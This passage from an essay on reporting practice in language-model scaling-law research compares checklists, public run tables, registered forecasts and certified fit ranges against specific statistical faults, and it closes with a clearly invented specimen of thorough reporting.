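| Training setup | 8 | The number and sizes of the models, their data, how the authors counted parameters and compute, how they chose settings such as the learning rate, and whether the code is public |
| Data collection | 5 | Whether checkpoints are public, how many per model enter the fit, which metric the authors used and whether they modified it |
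| Fitting | 6 | The fitting loss, the algorithm, its settings and starting values, any dropped points, and how the authors checked the law |

Filling in the checklist takes little work, since it requires no new runs and the researchers already know most of the answers. The checklist would catch undisclosed exclusions because it includes a question about whether the fit uses every data point, with dropped outliers as an example.

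The question about starting values is also useful. When Li and colleagues fitted the recovered Chinchilla runs starting only from the published constants, the optimizer returned almost the same law. A search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

The checklist is weaker on uncertainty. It includes confidence intervals only once, as one of three ways to check a law, alongside extrapolation and goodness of fit. None of its questions cover random seeds or repeated runs. It also has a question on whether checkpoints are public but none on whether the final losses are, though a table of losses would be much smaller and easier to use for refitting the law.

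In their own sample answers, Li and colleagues list 74 combinations of model size and data and say that they generally dropped no outliers. They say they checked their law only by comparing it with published ones. A researcher can therefore answer every question and still report a law with no uncertainty interval and no test on larger models.

The checklist probably wouldn't have caught the faulty Chinchilla bootstrap either. The Chinchilla paper has an entry in every column of the survey's table of fitting details. The entry for the fitting loss is correct, but it doesn't show that the team averaged the loss instead of summing it.

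An appendix gives more direct advice, such as training models with a wide range of tokens per parameter and fitting fewer constants at a time. It also recommends fixing the learning rate, or setting it by a formula, because this made the fits more stable. The learning-rate advice is doubtful, because a stable fit can still be wrong, and different fixed learning rates gave very different scaling laws in the same paper. The researchers warn that no set of rules guarantees a good fit.

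### Checklists for machine learning in general

The NeurIPS conference introduced its checklist in 2021, taking some of the wording from an earlier machine-learning reproducibility checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). Organizers now reject papers that omit the checklist, without sending them to reviewers.

The seventh item asks about error bars. The guidelines from NeurIPS tell authors to state:

- which source of variation the bars capture, such as the starting parameters or the split between training and test data
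- how they calculated the bars, and under what assumptions
- whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error

Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason, and the guidelines list high compute requirements as an example. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. But the item doesn't separate seed noise from fitting uncertainty, so an author who cites the compute needed for repeated runs can also leave out a bootstrap interval.

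The older *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for "the exact number of training and evaluation runs", which the NeurIPS error-bar item doesn't. This is useful for a scaling study because even from "one per setting", readers can tell that the study didn't measure seed noise. NeurIPS also asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more compute than the reported experiments. A "yes" could alert readers to missing runs, but it wouldn't show which runs were missing or why.

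REFORMS is a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, in fields such as medicine and social science. Kapoor, Cantrell and 17 colleagues present it in *REFORMS checklist template*. Researchers who use it report which data they excluded and why, how uncertain their results are and how they calculated the uncertainty, and where they don't expect the findings to hold.

Two of the items proposed by Kapoor and colleagues would also help researchers avoid counting many checkpoints from one training run as independent data. If a dataset has 10,000 rows from 5,000 patients, Kapoor and colleagues want authors to report both numbers. A scaling-law study could similarly report the number of checkpoints and the number of runs. They also want authors to keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split between training and test data, and a scaling-law study could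 do the same with checkpoints from one run.

Most of the items can be answered in a few sentences. The one that takes the most work is a script that reproduces every result, which the researchers admit is a demanding standard. They let authors and referees decide which items apply, so a paper could still omit its uncertainty.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives more detailed advice on exclusions. It advises researchers to write the exclusion rule before the experiment, never to drop a run because its main result was bad, and to report how many runs they dropped. If the exclusions noticeably change the main result, researchers should report it with and without those runs. For a scaling law, reporting both versions requires one more fit, and it would have shown readers the effect of many of the exclusions described earlier.

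### Publishing the runs and registering the forecast

A table of every run may be the most useful thing a scaling-law paper can publish, because outsiders can use it to redo the whole analysis. It should include the excluded runs and each run's seed, because without them readers could still miss some of the faults they would miss in the paper.

A table of 400 runs would also be easy to publish, since it would take up well under a megabyte and NeurIPS (2026) accepts up to 100 megabytes of supplementary material. The conference's handbook encourages researchers who release new datasets to use a long-term repository and a permanent identifier, or to explain why they can't. Researchers may not think of a table of training runs as a dataset, so it would help to say explicitly that the advice applies.

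There is good evidence that other researchers use such data when they can get it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* came with a public collection of losses and test scores, which Kricheli and colleagues later used in their study of how researchers choose runs. They started with 206 candidate papers but found only 24 that fitted a law in both model size and data and described the runs well enough to check. Some of the rest fitted other kinds of law, so the count doesn't measure how often papers withhold details about their runs. Kricheli and colleagues also released all of their own models.

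Registering a forecast takes even less effort if a laboratory already plans to train the larger model. OpenAI and Marin have voluntarily registered forecasts. A good registration would include the equation, the runs used to fit it, a prediction interval and a rule for scoring the forecast.

There is less agreement on whether to require any of this. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, would mandate only stronger norms of openness about code, data and models, and approvingly quotes the view that preregistration is valuable but shouldn't be compulsory. This order of priority seems sensible for scaling laws, because a public table lets other people test many claims, including ones the original researchers never considered, while a registered forecast tests one prediction.

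### Proposals from 2026

In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei proposed that researchers report the range of forecasts from all curves that fit nearly as well as the best one, rather than choose a single curve. Their method rewrites the curve's equation so that increasing any constant can only raise the predicted loss for every training run. The lowest and highest values of the constants in a region then limit every prediction from that region, and the program uses these limits to decide which regions to discard.

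To report such a range, a researcher would state the equation, the limits of the search and the tolerance, which is how much worse than the best fit a curve may be. The choice of tolerance matters a great deal. It is 1 percent in the paper's main example, but a tolerance doesn't directly correspond to a confidence level. If researchers minimize squared error and the errors are normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the fitted curve corresponds roughly to a tolerance of 80 percent with ten runs and three constants, or 4 percent with 100 runs and five constants. Choosing the tolerance this way would make ranges from different studies easier to compare.

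Certifying a tight range of forecasts still takes too much computation for the five-constant Chinchilla equation, but certifying that one fit is close to the best possible is practical. That check would probably have shown that the original Chinchilla estimate was not close to the best fit. However, the method assumes the equation is correct and ignores seed noise.

The quick test of planned token-to-parameter ratios by Kricheli and colleagues is also specific to scaling laws. Let k stand for each planned number of tokens per parameter, and β for the data exponent. The plan passes if

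variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + average of k^(−2β))² / 100

With β = 0.28, the earlier example of runs split equally between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes the check because the left side is 0.0151 and the right side is 0.0123. An equal split between 20 and 100 fails because the left side is only 0.0061. The calculation takes minutes, but passing doesn't guarantee a precise fit, and the check doesn't test whether the equation is right.

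*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data (2026)* proposes reporting standards based on how much results vary between teams. Several groups independently implemented the same written protocol with the same random seed. Across 71 combinations of dataset and model, the fitted exponent varied between groups by about 14 percent on average. The researchers recommend that a study by one group use an interval at least wide enough to include this variation, and that claims of a difference between two exponents require a gap of about 15 percent.

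The warning is useful, but the numbers are a poor general standard. The variation was below 5 percent in about half of the combinations and 30 percent or more in a seventh, and the researchers think variation that large is more consistent with programming errors. The 15 percent rule also looks too lenient when the exponents come from different teams. If each exponent has a standard deviation of 14 percent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 20 percent, so a gap of 15 percent could easily be due to chance. The models were also small and used tabular data, so the right figure for language models could be quite different.

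### Which faults each proposal would catch

In the table, "yes" means that following the proposal would reveal the fault or let outsiders find it. "Partly" means that this depends on the case or on how fully the authors answer.

| Proposal | Seed noise ignored | Faulty bootstrap | Undisclosed exclusions | Near-equal fits | Wrong equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law checklist | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
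| NeurIPS checklist | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| REFORMS | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Exclusion rules set in advance | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Public table of all runs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Registered forecast | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, after the large run |
| Certified range of fits | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Check on tokens per parameter | No | No | No | Partly | No |

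A public table does best, but readers can't use it to estimate seed noise if the researchers trained each model once and no two runs are similar. None of the proposals requires repeated runs. They also can't rule out a change in the trend beyond the largest run, so a laboratory could follow all of them and still make a bad forecast.

The table also omits mistakes in the setup that affect every run, such as the one in the study by Kaplan and colleagues. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the Kaplan paper described its training settings and how it counted parameters, so disclosure alone didn't prevent the error. To find it, someone had to suspect that those choices mattered and run the experiment differently.

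### Objections

The scaling-law checklist, the NeurIPS checklist and REFORMS have 72 questions in total, many of them overlapping, and a small team could reasonably object to answering them all. But the most useful items for a scaling law are a table, a list of exclusions and a bootstrap, which together might take a day. A team that trains only small models can also repeat some of its training runs.

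Repeated runs become a much larger burden when researchers compare two training methods. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* says that detecting a small difference takes nearly 80 pairs of runs, where "small" means a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences. That number seems too low, because the usual formula gives about 200 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 80 pairs, the chance is only a little over 40 percent. Requiring enough seeds to detect any difference would be impractical for language models. It would be more reasonable to ask researchers to report the noise and avoid claiming differences smaller than they could detect.

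A company may not want competitors to know how its models improve with scale. NeurIPS accepts proprietary code as a reason not to release it. Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold code or model weights, but a weaker one for withholding losses that the company has already published in a graph. A table of Chinchilla's losses would mainly have given others more accurate figures than they could read off the graph. A company that keeps both the graph and the table private can still publish an uncertainty interval, though outsiders will have to trust its calculation.

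Authors can answer "yes" to a question about error bars without having measured the main source of variation, as some of the NeurIPS answers quoted earlier show. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS question. The 2023 version added a reference to statistical significance, and the 2024 version added instructions about what the bars should represent. But Recht also thinks it is good to check whether a randomized method gives stable results. Replacing some yes-or-no questions with requests for a number, such as how many runs the study used at each setting, could reduce box-ticking.

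Requiring every paper to report an interval could produce more misleadingly narrow ones like Chinchilla's, especially if authors use software they don't understand. This is a good reason to also require the run table and fitting code, so that others can check the interval. NeurIPS already asks authors to state what an interval covers, but the request helps only if reviewers take it seriously.

### Whether checklists change practice

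There is little evidence that checklists have improved scaling-law papers. The survey by Li and colleagues allows a rough comparison of papers from before and after NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, because it gives dates for 50 of its 51 papers.

| Date in the survey | Papers | With analysis code | With a validated law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 2022–2023 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
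| 2024 | 14 | 9 | 9 |

Neither practice became more common in the two years after the checklist began. Both were more common among the 2024 papers, but a three-year delay makes the checklist an unlikely cause. Some of those papers examined earlier scaling laws, which is a particular reason to share code. The numbers are also small, many of the papers appeared at other venues, and "validated" usually meant that a paper tested its extrapolation, not that it reported an interval. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against a large, immediate effect, and it can't rule out a modest one.

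Counting confidence intervals in recent NeurIPS papers, as Király and colleagues did for 2017, would be more informative, and an experiment would be better still. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so it could ask a random half of authors how many runs they did at each setting and check whether they report uncertainty more often than the other half.

### A specimen paragraph

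Reporting a scaling law properly doesn't take much space. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* already includes part of what is needed. For one law, it gives an average held-out error of 0.0116, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0092 to 0.0142 from 10,000 resamples, and notes what the interval leaves out.

The paragraph below is an example of more detailed reporting, using an invented scaling law. A laboratory that couldn't afford three seeds at every budget could repeat only the smaller runs and accept a wider interval.

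> The team trained 25 language models at eight compute budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, with three seeds per budget and one replacement run. Following a rule written before training began, it excluded one run at the largest budget because a hardware failure had scrambled the training data. The law fitted to the other 24 runs is L = 1.80 + 0.90 × (C/10^20)^(−0.150), where L is loss and C is training compute in FLOP. The team computed 95 percent intervals from 4,000 bootstrap refits, each repeating the full search for the best constants. The interval is 0.146 to 0.154 for the exponent and 1.77 to 1.83 for the loss floor. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.004. Before training a held-out model at 10^22 FLOP, the team registered a forecast of 2.251, with a 95 percent prediction interval of 2.241 to 2.261. The measured loss was 2.256, an error of 0.005. The forecast for 10^23 FLOP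 is 2.12, with an interval of 2.11 to 2.13. Including the excluded run changes the exponent to 0.153 and this forecast to 2.13. The intervals cover seed noise and uncertainty in the constants, but not a change in the trend at larger scales. The fitting code and a table of all runs, including the excluded and held-out ones, are available at (permanent link).
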